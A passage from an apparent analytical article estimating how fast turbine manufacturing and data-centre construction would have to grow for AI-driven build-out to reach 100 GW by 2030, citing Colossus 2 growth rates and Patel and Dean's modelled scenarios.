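Turbine production would be slower to change, because it needs castings, machine tools and trained workers. Developing a new turbine takes seven to ten years, according to TBPN Digest, so AI-designed turbines would have to get through testing much faster than any have before. If AI helped to open new factories at the start of 2029 and cut the time on site from 18 months to six, the factories would have 18 months to produce 128 GW, or 85 GW a year. That is about one and a half times the 57 GW or so that the three big makers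 now produce each year, and the new factories would have to reach that rate almost from the day they opened.

To reach 100 GW by the end of 2030, construction would also have to speed up right away to nearly 500 MW a week. Colossus 2 has been growing at less than 20 MW a week, including cooling. In the most aggressive case that Patel and Dean modeled, in which AI raises economic growth to 30% a year by 2035, the leading company does not add a gigawatt a week until 2036. Even at that rate, it would need about two years to add 100 GW.
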